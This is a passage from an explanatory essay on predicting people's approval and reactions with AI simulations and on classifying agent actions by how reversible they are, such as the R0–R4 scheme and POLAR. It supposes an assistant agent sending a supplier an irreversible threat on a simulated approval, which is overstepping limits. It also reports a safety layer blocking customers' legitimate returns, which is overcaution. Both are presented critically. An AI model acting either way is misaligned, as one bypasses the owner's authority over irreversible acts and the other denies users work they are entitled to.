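Dividing the simulation's accuracy by people's own consistency gives a score of 72.8 / 79.5, or about 92%. Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* reported 85% on this scale for the first version. This ratio overstates how well a simulation captures individuals, because giving everyone the most common answer is right 59.3% of the time and so already scores 75%. The interview and survey data closed about 65% of the gap between the demographic simulation and people's own consistency ((72.8 − 60.4) / (79.5 − 60.4)),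 which is a more informative measure.

This is still much better than Peng and colleagues' result, probably in part because the answers were easier to predict. The survey asks about lasting matters such as religion, family and politics, which the interviews also covered. Park and colleagues estimate that participants directly answered about one in ten of the survey questions in their interviews, and that another four in ten answers could be inferred from what they said. Many of the outcomes in the digital-twin study, by contrast, were reactions to new situations.

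The advantage of the interviews disappeared when participants made decisions with real money. In five economic games, such as dividing a sum with another player, the simulations with interview and survey data were off by 0.29 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Demographic simulations were off by 0.27, and predicting the average choice for every participant was off by 0.28. People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. The games are arguably closer to the shop owner's situation than the survey is, since she has to react to a specific act that affects her business.

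Several of the researchers have since founded or acquired shares in companies that sell simulations of people, but they designed the study and collected the data before that.

### Whether stronger models simulate people better

Park and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 was 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o on the survey, with no clear gain on the economic games. Some of the improvement seems to come from more consistent answers. GPT-4o's answers varied more between runs, and the two models were indistinguishable on the survey after the researchers corrected for such variation.

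Peng and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and got no improvement. They also trained a conventional statistical model to predict each outcome from the same personal data, using the real answers of up to 650 other participants. The correlation between its predictions and people's answers stayed below 0.29. This suggests that the 500 answers contain little more information about how someone will respond to a new situation for a stronger model to extract. Different data about the person might help more.

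In the customer-service tests, scores on Zhou and colleagues' index rose for OpenAI's models, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1, but fell for Google's, from 74.7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 61.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude 3 Haiku, one of the oldest of the 31 models, had the best score for predicting users' ratings, at 78.3, compared with 75.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 72.1 for GPT-5.1.

One plausible reason is that developers train models to be clear, patient and helpful, which doesn't prepare them to play a curt customer who forgets the order number. Training models specifically to simulate users hasn't solved the problem, since the best of the four specialised simulators scored only 67.2. But Zhou and colleagues didn't test any model as recent as Opus 5.5, so their results may not apply to the newest models.

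### A perfect copy made in the morning

Even a perfect model of the owner might not predict her response. Suppose that at nine in the morning the assistant could make an exact copy of her and ask it whether she would approve of threatening the supplier. The copy says yes, so the assistant sends the threat. At noon the supplier calls the owner about something else and mentions that a flood has ruined his warehouse. When she reads the threat that evening, she knows about the flood and is appalled.

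The copy was wrong because the owner's response depended on information that she didn't have in the morning. Better copying wouldn't have helped, since the owner herself would have said yes at nine. What would have helped is a better question, such as "Would you still approve if you learned that his warehouse had flooded?" A perfect copy would answer that correctly too. The probability that she approves in the evening is

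P(approves) = Σ P(approves | news) × P(news),

where the sum covers everything she might learn during the day, including nothing. The copy can supply the first factor for any news that the assistant thinks to ask about. It can't supply the second, because the chance of a flood is a fact about the supplier's warehouse, not about the owner.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that she gets a call about a flood, and that she would approve with 10% probability if she does and 95% if she hears nothing new. The overall probability of approval is then 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10, or about 70%. An assistant that ignored the possible call would have estimated 95%.

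The news could also include the supplier's reaction to the threat.

A second argument against relying on a copy is that people answer the same question differently on different days. In Park and colleagues' study, participants changed about one answer in five within two weeks. Some changes must have been caused by things that happened after the copy was made, like the noon call or a bad night's sleep. Others may have been careless clicks, or answers to questions on which the person had no firm view.

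If the owner's answer is partly random, even a perfect copy of her can give the assistant only a well-calibrated probability that she will approve. If the assistant runs the copy a hundred times and it approves ninety times, the best prediction is that she will approve, and that prediction will be wrong about one time in ten.

This limit isn't the same as people's consistency with themselves. If someone says yes with probability p, independently each time, her answers on two occasions agree with probability

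p² + (1 − p)².

If a person has a 90% chance of answering yes each time they are asked a question, two of their answers will match 82% of the time, but a model that always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time. A good enough model could therefore beat the 79.5% self-consistency that Park and colleagues measured, so that figure is a benchmark but not an upper limit on accuracy. The calculation assumes that people don't remember their first answers. Park and colleagues think some did, which would have made them look more consistent than they were.

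The remaining argument is that some preferences form only when a person is asked to choose. If the owner has never thought about threatening anyone, her old messages contain no answer, and a digital twin built from them has to guess. The argument is weaker against a perfect copy of her, because the copy would form the same preference she would if it were asked.

But the assistant would have to present the choice to the copy and the owner in the same way. At nine, the copy considers a draft that the assistant can still change, while in the evening the owner faces a message that has already gone to a man she spoke to at noon. The way a choice is presented can matter even when the facts are the same. In some well-known experiments, adding a third option changes people's preference between the first two. Peng and colleagues' twins failed to reproduce two effects of this kind.

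The assistant could make a new copy after the noon call, but that copy wouldn't reflect what happens at three. It could instead ask the owner at half past twelve. Her answer might still change by the evening, but it would be her own decision. It is debatable whether a copy's agreement could ever count as permission.

### Responses that stay the same

Most days there is no such telephone call, and many of a person's responses are stable. Park and colleagues' participants repeated about four in five of their answers after two weeks, and were more consistent on some topics than others. The correlation between first and second answers was 0.92 for religious identity and beliefs, but 0.75 for confidence in the leaders of institutions. Simulations were also more accurate on stable topics. Given interview and survey data, Opus 5.5 matched 74.7% of answers on the third of questions where opinions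 change least over the years, and 68.8% on the third where they change most.

Much of what the shop assistant needs to know is stable in this way. The owner will want correct stock figures both this evening and next month, and enough money in the account for the rent before anyone pays a $2,000 deposit. The assistant could predict this from a few rules she has stated herself, without a digital twin.

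The reply is less convincing for the threat. None of these studies asked people twice whether they approved of an assistant's action on their behalf, so the figure of four in five may not apply. The assistant can at least check how easily its prediction could fail by listing what the owner might plausibly learn before she reads the message: that the warehouse flooded, that the goods are already on a lorry, or that the supplier's other customers are waiting too. If any of these would change her yes to a no, her approval at nine in the morning is weak evidence of what she will think that evening.

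## Predicting how other people will react

The shop owner might approve of a threat and still lose her supplier over it. To judge whether the threat is worth sending, the assistant has to predict what the supplier would do after reading it, after a polite reminder, and after no message at all. The difference between his response to the threat and his response to an alternative is the threat's treatment effect. If he ships the goods on Friday after the threat but would have shipped them then anyway, the threat didn't speed up the shipment.

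### Two drafts

Suppose the shop is writing to many people at once and the assistant has two drafts. Real recipients would respond well to draft A 50% of the time and to draft B 55% of the time. A simulator predicts 53% for A and 51% for B.

| | Draft A | Draft B | Effect of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real recipients | 50% | 55% | +5 points |
| Simulator | 53% | 51% | −2 points |
| Simulator's error | +3 points | −4 points | −7 points |

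The simulator's predictions are close for both drafts but rank them in the wrong order. Its error in the effect is its error for B minus its error for A, so small errors in opposite directions add up, while errors in the same direction cancel. A cruder simulator that predicted 70% and 75% would be off by 20 points on each draft but get the effect exactly right.

Running the first simulator a million times would only make its estimates of 53% and 51% more precise. A trial with real people could find the better draft, but it would need roughly 1,600 recipients per draft to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. Smaller differences require even larger trials, so simulation is most tempting when the difference is small, but that is also when small errors in the simulation can reverse the choice.

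Whether the errors cancel depends on how the drafts differ. If simulated people are more agreeable than real ones by the same amount for both drafts, the comparison still works. It fails if one draft makes real people angry and the simulator doesn't reproduce that anger, which is a serious risk when the assistant compares a threat with a polite reminder.

### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether more realistic simulations also estimate effects better. They used a climate change experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. Most participants received one of 11 interventions, such as a summary of the scientific consensus or the task of writing a letter to future generations, and a control group received none. The experiment then measured participants' belief in climate change,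 their support for climate policies, and their willingness to act, scored by the number of trees they got planted through a task.

Three language models predicted each participant's answers from the participant's profile and the text of any intervention. On a scale from 0 to 100, their predictions were off by 24.3 to 26.1 points on average. Two simple regressions, statistical formulas fitted to real answers, did slightly better, with average errors of 23.0 and 23.7 points. But the models' estimates of the interventions' effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points, compared with 4.3 to 4.4 for the regressions.

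Making a model's answers more realistic could make its predictions of effects less accurate. Li and Ji chose prompts by testing them on people in the control group, as a developer would have to do before running a real experiment. The most realistic prompt, which showed the model real answers from six similar people, increased the error in the predicted effect in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of tree planting, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another prompt, which had the model reason from a person's values to their actions, reduced the error in eight of the nine combinations. Its gains in realism were mixed, so a developer who selected for realism could easily have rejected it.

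Simulated behaviour also followed attitudes too closely. Among real participants, the correlation between believing in climate change and acting on it was 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's simulations it was 0.39 with the ordinary prompt and 0.75 with the prompt about values. A simulated supplier would therefore ship the goods if the message persuaded him and refuse if it offended him, whereas a real one may resent a threat and ship at once, or apologise warmly and do nothing.

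But this can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt about values produced both the strongest link and the smallest errors in the estimated effects. When Li and Ji told the model that behaviour changes less than attitudes do, its estimates of action improved for one intervention, barely changed for a second and got much worse for a third.

All three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) are small and old, and newer ones may estimate effects better. Li and Ji found the same mismatch in two further experiments with 20,785 people, but those were also about climate change. A developer using a new model or studying a new subject would still have to check the estimated effects against measured ones, because a model can give realistic answers and still get the effects wrong.

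Realistic explanations don't show that a simulation predicts people accurately. In *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, Pandey and Jajoo (2026) had 94 women in India rate three sunscreens and explain their ratings. Language models then simulated the women's reasons, which sounded plausible but often repeated the product description instead of matching what the women had written. Similarly, a simulated supplier threatened with losing a contract might say he gave in to save it, repeating the wording of the threat, while the real supplier is worried about his cash.

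### Seventy survey experiments

The best-known evidence for simulation comes from Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, who had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 American survey experiments. GPT-4 answered as fictional participants who varied in traits such as age and political views, and the researchers compared its answers under different treatments. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.81 between predicted and real effects over 156 comparisons. GPT-4 probably wasn't just remembering published results, because *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports that an early version of the study found a similarly high correlation for unpublished experiments that couldn't have been in GPT-4's training data. The same paper reports that GPT-4 did at least as well as human forecasters.

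GPT-4 predicted the sizes of the effects less accurately. It overestimated them about twofold, as human forecasters also do, according to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a report in the German newspaper taz. It was also much less accurate on 15 large studies with field experiments, which observe people outside a survey. A correlation doesn't reveal a twofold exaggeration, because doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged. An assistant may not need the size of an effect to rank two drafts, but the shop owner needs it to weigh a faster delivery against the chance of losing her supplier.

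To judge GPT-4's successes, Shao and colleagues compared them with a forecast of "no effect" for every experiment. They counted a prediction as a match if the data were precise enough to rule out an error of more than 0.20 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. GPT-4 matched 58 of the 156 effects. "No effect" would have matched 72, including 42 of GPT-4's 58. In those 42 cases the real effect was small and well measured, so a forecaster could have matched it by predicting "no effect" without reading the experiment.

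The other 16 matches are better evidence that GPT-4 responded to the treatments. A simulator with the same random variation but no response to the treatments would have averaged only 1.58 such matches. GPT-4's total also rose from 58 to 76 when Shao and colleagues rescaled its predictions for each experiment using results from the others. It seems to have been much better at telling large effects from small ones than at estimating their size.

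Other tests had similar results. *The AI interviewer* cites a study that predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments in economics with about 78% accuracy. It also cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. That weakness matters in the shop because a threat may work on most suppliers but backfire on one whose family has known the owner's family for years.

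### A newer model and a larger change

Shao and colleagues also tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on two experiments about social norms. One had 4,003 American participants, some of whom read that 79% of Americans think people in the country should try to fight global warming. Sonnet answered as each participant, both with and without this message.

The message changed people's intention to speak up about the climate by only 0.007 standard deviations. Sonnet predicted 0.028, which counted as a match. Across both experiments, Sonnet matched three of the four preregistered effects on intentions, but predicting no effect each time would have matched all four.

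The message did change people's beliefs about other Americans, by 0.351 standard deviations. Sonnet's simulated participants changed theirs by 0.065, less than a fifth as much. As in the real experiment, the simulated participants who had most underestimated support for climate action raised their estimates the most. Shao and colleagues decided to emphasise this outcome after seeing the results, so the comparison needs repeating on other experiments. But the other models that answered the question also understated the change. GPT-4 had instead exaggerated effects in the survey archive, so a developer can't correct every simulator's prediction by halving it.

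A third experiment shows that a simulator can miss a large effect when its simulated people are too thorough. Groups of five people shared facts to reach a decision, and an AI facilitator increased the number of facts they mentioned by 2.9 out of 30. In Sonnet's simulation, the increase was only 1.02. The simulated groups already mentioned 27.24 facts on average without a facilitator, so an increase of 2.9 was impossible. Similarly, a reminder would look useless in a simulation where the supplier never forgets an order.

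### One person's reply

These effects are averages over groups, but the shop needs to predict how one supplier will react. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) examined four sets of language-model predictions of particular people's answers, including those from Peng and colleagues' digital twins. In all four, the other participants' average answer to each question was a more accurate prediction than the model's, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100.

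People's departures from the average seem to be mostly stable rather than random, which makes them predictable in principle. Ahn and colleagues estimated that 61.2% of the variation around the average answers was stable, using a survey in which people had answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. Most of the stable part was specific to the question. For example, someone might like jazz more than most people do and coriander less. The language model captured about a tenth of this question-specific part, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question captured 58%.

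For the shop assistant, one record of how the supplier took an earlier complaint may therefore be more useful than a long description of his character. Training a model on other people's answers may not replace such a record. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model on past experiments, which brought its predictions for new studies 36% closer to the overall distribution of people's answers. But when Ahn and colleagues tested a model trained on the same collection of experiments, its predictions accounted for only 1.83% of the variation between individuals.

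A model can also be highly accurate without capturing much about the individual. Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes* describes a study in which 1,511 Serbian adults said how they would react to 56 social media posts, and 27 models predicted their reactions. The models were right 70.7% of the time, but always predicting the most common reactions would have been right about 79.3% of the time. When the only options were to like or dislike a post, the best models averaged about 65.5% accuracy across the two, compared with 50% for guessing.

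A few studies have tried to predict what a particular person will say next:

- **Speech:** Samaradivakara, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Say It*, recorded more than 1,000 hours of everyday conversation from 14 people who wore a smartwatch. A model found patterns in each person's past behaviour, such as deflecting when an authority figure challenges them but not when a peer does, and used them to predict the intention behind their next words. A judge model gave these predictions an average score of 0.597 out of 1. The score was 0.463 without the patterns and 0.460 with another person's, so the gain came from knowing the individual.
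- **Email:** Hong and Li (2026), in *Personalized Language Models for One-to-Many Private Communications*, predicted 216 replies that eight employees of the energy company Enron had sent to regular contacts. Their system, which learns how an author writes to each contact, came closer to the real wording and style on average than a model without that information. They couldn't show reliably which of its parts improved the style.
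- **Online discussion:** Fucci, Bacciu and colleagues (2026), in *Wiki-Talkie*, had models write the next comment of a particular Wikipedia editor. The overlap with the real comment never averaged more than 0.154 on a scale from 0 to 1. Examples of the editor's past comments helped more than a description of the editor. The models also wrote too few negative comments.

Low overlap doesn't always mean a bad prediction, because a supplier can word an agreement to ship the goods in many ways. The shortage of negative comments is more worrying. If a simulated supplier has the same bias, it will respond too graciously to a threat, and the owner won't see in rehearsal the reaction they most need to know about.

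None of these studies measured whether a person would have replied differently to a different message, and nobody can observe this directly for a single person. Once the supplier has read the threat, it is impossible to know how he would have answered the reminder alone, because the threat could change his answer to a reminder sent later. Researchers can measure an average effect by randomly assigning different messages to different people. An estimate for one person has to come from people who seem similar, which assumes that he would react as they did, or from his own past, which assumes that he hasn't changed.

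### Recipients who know the sender

Better data and models could reduce many of these errors, but there are two reasons to think some would remain. The first is that recipients may act strategically on what they know about the sender. A threat works only if the supplier believes it, and he will doubt it if he knows the owner has never dropped a supplier. If he learns that an assistant writes her messages and sends a threat whenever it predicts he will give in, he has a reason to refuse even when giving in would be better for him in the short term, because the assistant will learn from his refusal and threaten him less often.

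Strategic behaviour can still be predictable. Economists study such situations as Stackelberg games, in which one side commits to a course of action and the other then chooses its best response. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes these games as strongly related to predictions that change their own data. If the assistant knew the supplier's aims, his options and what he believed about the shop, it could work out his best response. But he has good reason to hide the facts that matter most, such as whether another buyer is waiting for the same goods. He may even benefit from responding at random, as poker players sometimes do when deciding whether to call a possible bluff, and then the best possible forecast is a probability.

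The argument matters most in long relationships, where each side can learn how the other behaves. It is much weaker for a single message to a stranger who knows nothing about the sender.

### Acting on a prediction

The other argument is that acting on a prediction can change the outcome it predicted. This becomes a problem when the recipient learns or guesses the forecast, or when many senders act on the same one. In other cases, using a forecast doesn't undermine it. For example, an assistant might predict that a supplier will ship by Friday if threatened. Sending the threat doesn't make that prediction wrong, because the prediction already assumes the threat, and the supplier can't react to a forecast the assistant keeps to itself.

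Suppose a hundred shops use the same assistant, trained on records from a time when threats were rare. It predicts that 80% of suppliers will give in to a threat, so it sends threats often. Suppliers get used to them, and the 80% estimate is soon out of date.

Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this problem a mathematical form. Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises when people respond to a model with those settings. The loss ℓ(θ; z) measures the model's error on one case z. A model is performatively stable if its settings θ* satisfy

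θ* = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(θ; z)], with z drawn from D(θ*).

*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) gives an equivalent condition for neural networks. No other settings would have a lower average error than θ* on the data that θ* brings about, so the developers would gain nothing by retraining the model.

Let P be the share of suppliers that the assistant expects to give in, and let R(P) be the share that do give in once the shops act on that forecast. If the loss is the squared error, the best forecast is the share that actually gives in, so the stability condition for a single forecast is P = R(P).

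Suppose that R(P) = 0.8 − 0.6P, because a higher forecast leads to more threats and more suppliers who ignore them. The stable forecast is then 0.5. If the developers start at 0.8 and keep replacing the forecast with the latest result, they get 0.32, then about 0.61, 0.44 and 0.54, gradually approaching 0.5. If suppliers react more strongly, so that R(P) = 1 − P, the stable forecast is still 0.5, but retraining from 0.8 makes the forecast alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 without ever reaching 0.5.

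Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges on a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved like a bowl) and the data don't shift too sharply when the model changes. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. They also point out that a stable model need not be the most accurate one, because a model with different settings might lead people to behave in ways that are easier to predict.

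### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Economists had debated a similar question in the 1950s, when some scholars doubted that anyone could publish a correct prediction about people who would read it. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, writing about election polls in the same year, replied that a forecaster can allow for the effect of the forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, sets out their argument. If publishing the forecast P leads to the outcome R(P), the forecaster needs a value P* for which

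R(P*) = P*.

Such a value exists if R is continuous and bounded. When P is a share between 0 and 1, a graph of R shows why. At P = 0 the curve is on or above the diagonal line where the outcome equals the forecast, and at P = 1 it is on or below that line. Because the curve has no jumps, it must meet the line somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which both papers used, extends this result to several quantities at once.

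The reply shows that people's reactions to a forecast do not always make it wrong. In the example above, the forecaster can tell every supplier that 50% of them will give in, and still be right.

It helps less with a single recipient. Suppose the supplier reads the assistant's forecast and is determined to prove it wrong. He gives in if the forecast puts the chance of his giving in below 50%, and refuses otherwise. R then jumps from 1 to 0 at 50% and never meets the diagonal, so no forecast that the assistant shows him can be correct. In a large group, some people would change their minds at 30% and others at 70%, which smooths out the jump.

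Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that calculating P* requires knowing R, including how far people will believe the announcement. Retraining may also fail to reach P*, as the second example showed. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

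The reply also doesn't make ordinary prediction any easier. Palacio-Vera quotes Grunberg and Modigliani's conclusion that the major difficulties are those of private predictions, which are never announced. The shop assistant's forecast is private, so allowing for the effects of publishing it would not correct a simulated supplier who is too polite.

More than one forecast can also be self-consistent. Suppose all of the supplier's customers have assistants that predict he is about to go bankrupt. Each customer demands its deposit back, which bankrupts him. If the assistants had predicted that he would survive, the customers would have left their money with him and he would have survived. Either forecast comes true if everyone believes it, so accuracy alone gives the assistants no reason to choose the one that keeps him in business.

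## Actions that cannot be undone

A forecast of the supplier's reaction will sometimes be wrong, and the owner will then want to take the message back. Whether an action can be undone depends on the circumstances as well as the kind of action. A deleted file is easy to restore if a copy exists, while a price change can be permanent for a customer who has already paid the new price.

### What reversibility depends on

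Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, call an action a reversible if it has an inverse a⁻¹ such that

exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) = id.

In words, carrying out the action and then its inverse leaves the world as if nothing had happened. The equation doesn't specify who carries out the inverse, or when. Waghmare and Sufi partly address this with three conditions for exact restoration (a full record, the authority to write it back and no outside exposure). Time matters too, because records expire and people eventually notice changes.

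Whether an action can be undone therefore depends on what state was saved, who would restore it, how much time they have and whom the change has already reached. Suppose the shop assistant deletes last year's invoices. The owner can restore them if she has a backup, but the assistant can't if only the owner has the password, and nobody can once the backup service discards its copies after 30 days. If the owner's accountant has meanwhile filed a tax return from the incomplete folder, restoring the invoices won't correct the return.

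Someone also has to decide which differences between the original and restored states count. When Waghmare and Sufi tested recovery in Git, a program that records successive versions of files, they compared the files and the recorded history but ignored internal logs and timestamps. Hardly any restoration would be exact if every timestamp had to match.

The same action can be reversible on one computer and not on another. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the tab and reopened it. Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari left the box empty. None of the three restored unsaved text in an editor with formatting. The browsers' settings and the test methods also differed, so the browsers may not explain the difference. Still, a fixed label of "reversible" or "irreversible" for closing a tab would be wrong in some of these cases.

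### Restoration, compensation and severity

Restoration brings back the earlier state, while compensation leads to a different state that the person concerned accepts instead, such as a booking cancelled for a fee. The new state can differ only slightly from the earlier one. When Waghmare and Sufi created a database table with automatic numbering and then removed it, an empty internal table remained, which few people would mind.

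Researchers can disagree about when compensation is possible, because it depends on what people accept. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, since the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi treat any intended delivery to an outsider as irreversible, and their rules don't let an operator lower that rating. Zhai and colleagues' view suits an email with the wrong meeting time, because a correction that arrives before the meeting removes the harm. The threat to the supplier is better treated as irreversible, since an apology may calm him but he will still know that the shop was prepared to threaten him.

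Irreversibility is also different from severity. Sending the supplier a thank-you note is irreversible but harmless. An accidental order for $50,000 of lamps may be fully refundable but still leave the shop unable to pay wages until the refund arrives. Waghmare and Sufi therefore don't propose reversibility as a substitute for judging how serious an action is or whether the user has authorised it.

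### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi grade tool calls from R0 to R4 and suggest how much freedom an agent should have in each class. Their criteria give roughly these results for the shop.

| Class | Criterion | Suggested rule | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act | (a) Read the order history |
| R1, restorable | The agent's side has a record of the old state and can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | (b) Edit a private stock sheet after saving a copy |
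| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or use an agreed budget | Pay a deposit that is refundable minus $50 |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | (b) Edit a sheet that only the software provider can restore |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the result | Never act alone | (c) Threaten the supplier; (d) pay the non-refundable deposit |

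An action with several effects belongs to the highest class among them, and a call the system doesn't recognise counts as R4. The second supplier might return the deposit as a favour, but the assistant can't count on that, so (d) stays in R4, though the owner can still authorise it.

Even action (a) is R0 only while the records stay inside the shop. An agent that has read private data can disclose it in a request to a website. Once an agent has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore raises to R4 any call that could send that data out, unless the operator has approved the destination.

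In a catalogue of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, 333 change nothing and are classed as R0. Of the 203 that change something, 115 are R4 and only 31 are R1. These figures count the available tools, and agents may use some far more often than others.

Developers already attach safety labels to many tools, so Waghmare and Sufi translated the labels into their classes. A read-only tool became R0, and any other tool that reaches outsiders became R4. Among tools that stay within a closed system, the destructive ones became R3 and the rest R1. Of the 481 tools they could compare, the labels gave 85 a higher class than the catalogue did and 33 a lower one. This is partly because no label covers compensation, so none of the 13 tools that the catalogue places in R2 received that class. If an agent needed approval for every action classed R2 or higher, relying on the labels would let it use 20 tools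 without the approval that the catalogue requires, and make it ask unnecessarily about 41 others.

That standard is itself uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi drafted the catalogue with help from AI and still describe its ratings as drafts. To check them, Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed in batches. Only 75 of Sufi's ratings matched the catalogue, while 67 were higher and six were lower.

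The ratings disagree mostly in the middle classes. Sufi's ratings matched 28 of the 34 R0 tools in the sample and 30 of the 34 R4 tools, but only one of the 31 R1 tools. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, and weighting the results by the true size of each class raises the overall match to about 74%. However, a single coauthor approving an AI's suggestions is not an independent check. The poor match for R1 matters in practice because an agent may make R1 changes without asking. Sufi moved 15 of these tools to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. The differences partly reflect assumptions about who can carry out a recovery and whether an outsider might see the change. If the higher ratings are right, very few tools make changes that an agent can simply reverse.

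### Restoring a file can erase a colleague's work

Restoring a backup undoes every change made since it was saved, including changes people wanted to keep. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file, had a second writer change it afterwards, and then restored the saved copy. In all eight tests, this erased the second writer's work.

A three-way merge did better. It compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current file to work out who changed what. In all four tests where the two edits were in separate paragraphs, it removed the agent's edit and kept the other writer's. When both edits changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

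Other tests gave similar results. In Git, the standard command for undoing the latest change removed a colleague's newer contribution from the history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file survived on disk. In a database, removing a table the agent had created also removed a row someone had added to it. The database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check that only compared it with the original would have reported success. A better check also tests whether other people's later work is intact.

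Suppose the shop's assistant edits the stock sheet at nine, and the owner enters a delivery of 12 lamps at noon. If the assistant undoes its edit at one by restoring its nine o'clock copy, it will also erase the delivery. An edit can therefore become harder to reverse during the day, even if the backup is kept for years.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these tests to probe particular weaknesses and ran them on artificial files, with one person writing at a time. The tests show that the failures can happen, but not how often agents cause them.

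### The agent's memory and the world

An operator can always roll back an agent's memory by deleting the latest steps from the model's context, but can only partly undo the agent's effects on the world. Zhai and colleagues use this distinction to decide what an agent should do when the user changes the instructions during a task. Their method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions and returns the agent's memory to the point just before it. The agent then undoes or compensates for what it did after that point, where it can, and makes a new plan.

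Suppose the assistant has read the order history, edited the stock sheet, booked a van with a $40 cancellation fee and drafted a notice to customers. The owner now says she doesn't want a van. The assistant should return to the point just after the edit, pay the $40 and continue from there, because going back further would waste a good edit. Zhai and colleagues prove that this choice minimises the total of compensation and abandoned work, provided that neither decreases as the assistant goes back further. In 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3 on simulated tools, the method did about as well as starting from scratch, which wasted 14.6 times as many steps.

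They also prove that no planning method can avoid the cost of compensation once an agent has taken a conflicting compensable action. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it means that an operator can reduce these costs only by changing the tools or by scheduling irreversible steps late in the work.

Zhai and colleagues also infer, less convincingly, that an agent taking n steps should expect to take at least (1 − ρ)n actions with unavoidable costs, where ρ is the share of its tools that are reversible or change nothing. But ρ doesn't account for how often the agent uses each tool. If two of an assistant's five tools make irreversible changes, it could still make a hundred calls without using either.

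Rolling back only the assistant's memory can do harm, because if the operator returns it to a point before the assistant sent the threat, the assistant will have no record of sending it and may send it again. Waghmare and Sufi point to ACRFence, a system that records irreversible effects to limit such repetition.

### Searching for an inverse before acting

Researchers were measuring reversibility long before language models could call tools. In classical planning, an action is reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the original state. Reinforcement learning researchers then tried to train agents to recognise reversible actions. Eysenbach and colleagues (2017) trained agents to return to their starting state and to avoid states from which they probably couldn't return. Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict which of two observations usually comes first.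 If broken cups always come after whole ones, breaking a cup is probably irreversible. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which penalises an agent for making other states harder to reach. An agent that bricks up a doorway loses points for the rooms it can no longer enter, even if its task never required entering them.

Learning reversibility by trial and error is a poor option for an assistant with one supplier to lose. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, use hand-written rules instead. For each tool that changes something, an expert writes down whether another tool can reverse it, and under what conditions. When the agent proposes a call, POLAR combines these rules with the current contents of the database and looks for a sequence of calls that would undo it. Each step u in that sequence receives a score φ(u) between 0 and 1:

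- An exact inverse scores w, the expert's confidence in the rule.
- An inverse that works only under some condition scores w if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.
- Compensation scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss stands for something like a cancellation fee.
- A step that uses something up for good, or has an external side effect, scores 0.

The score of the whole sequence π is that of its weakest step:

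φ(π) = min φ(u), over all steps u in π.

POLAR blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. For example, suppose the shop assistant's plan is to reserve some lamps and order a van. Releasing the lamps scores 1. Cancelling the van, with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1, scores 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, so the plan passes. Adding the non-refundable deposit lowers the score to 0, so POLAR blocks the plan.

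Kang and colleagues tested this with six small and medium-sized models on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench, the customer-service test. The average task score rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and subject. Qwen3-8B improved from 0.351 to 0.462 on airline tasks, while GPT-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on retail tasks. In the retail tests, POLAR most often blocked the tool that handled returns of delivered goods. A customer who asks for a return wants the external effect that receives a score of 0, so refusing it can make the agent useless without making anyone safer.

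The airline gains may not come from the search for an inverse either. Kang and colleagues tested a variant of POLAR that could use only exact inverses. The airline rules contain none, so the variant blocked nearly every change, yet Qwen3-8B's score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same set of tests. Making fewer changes might have been enough to raise the score. POLAR also never carries out the inverse sequences it finds, so a high score means that the expert's rules allow a recovery, but the recovery could still fail.

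### Messages, refunds and a deleted database

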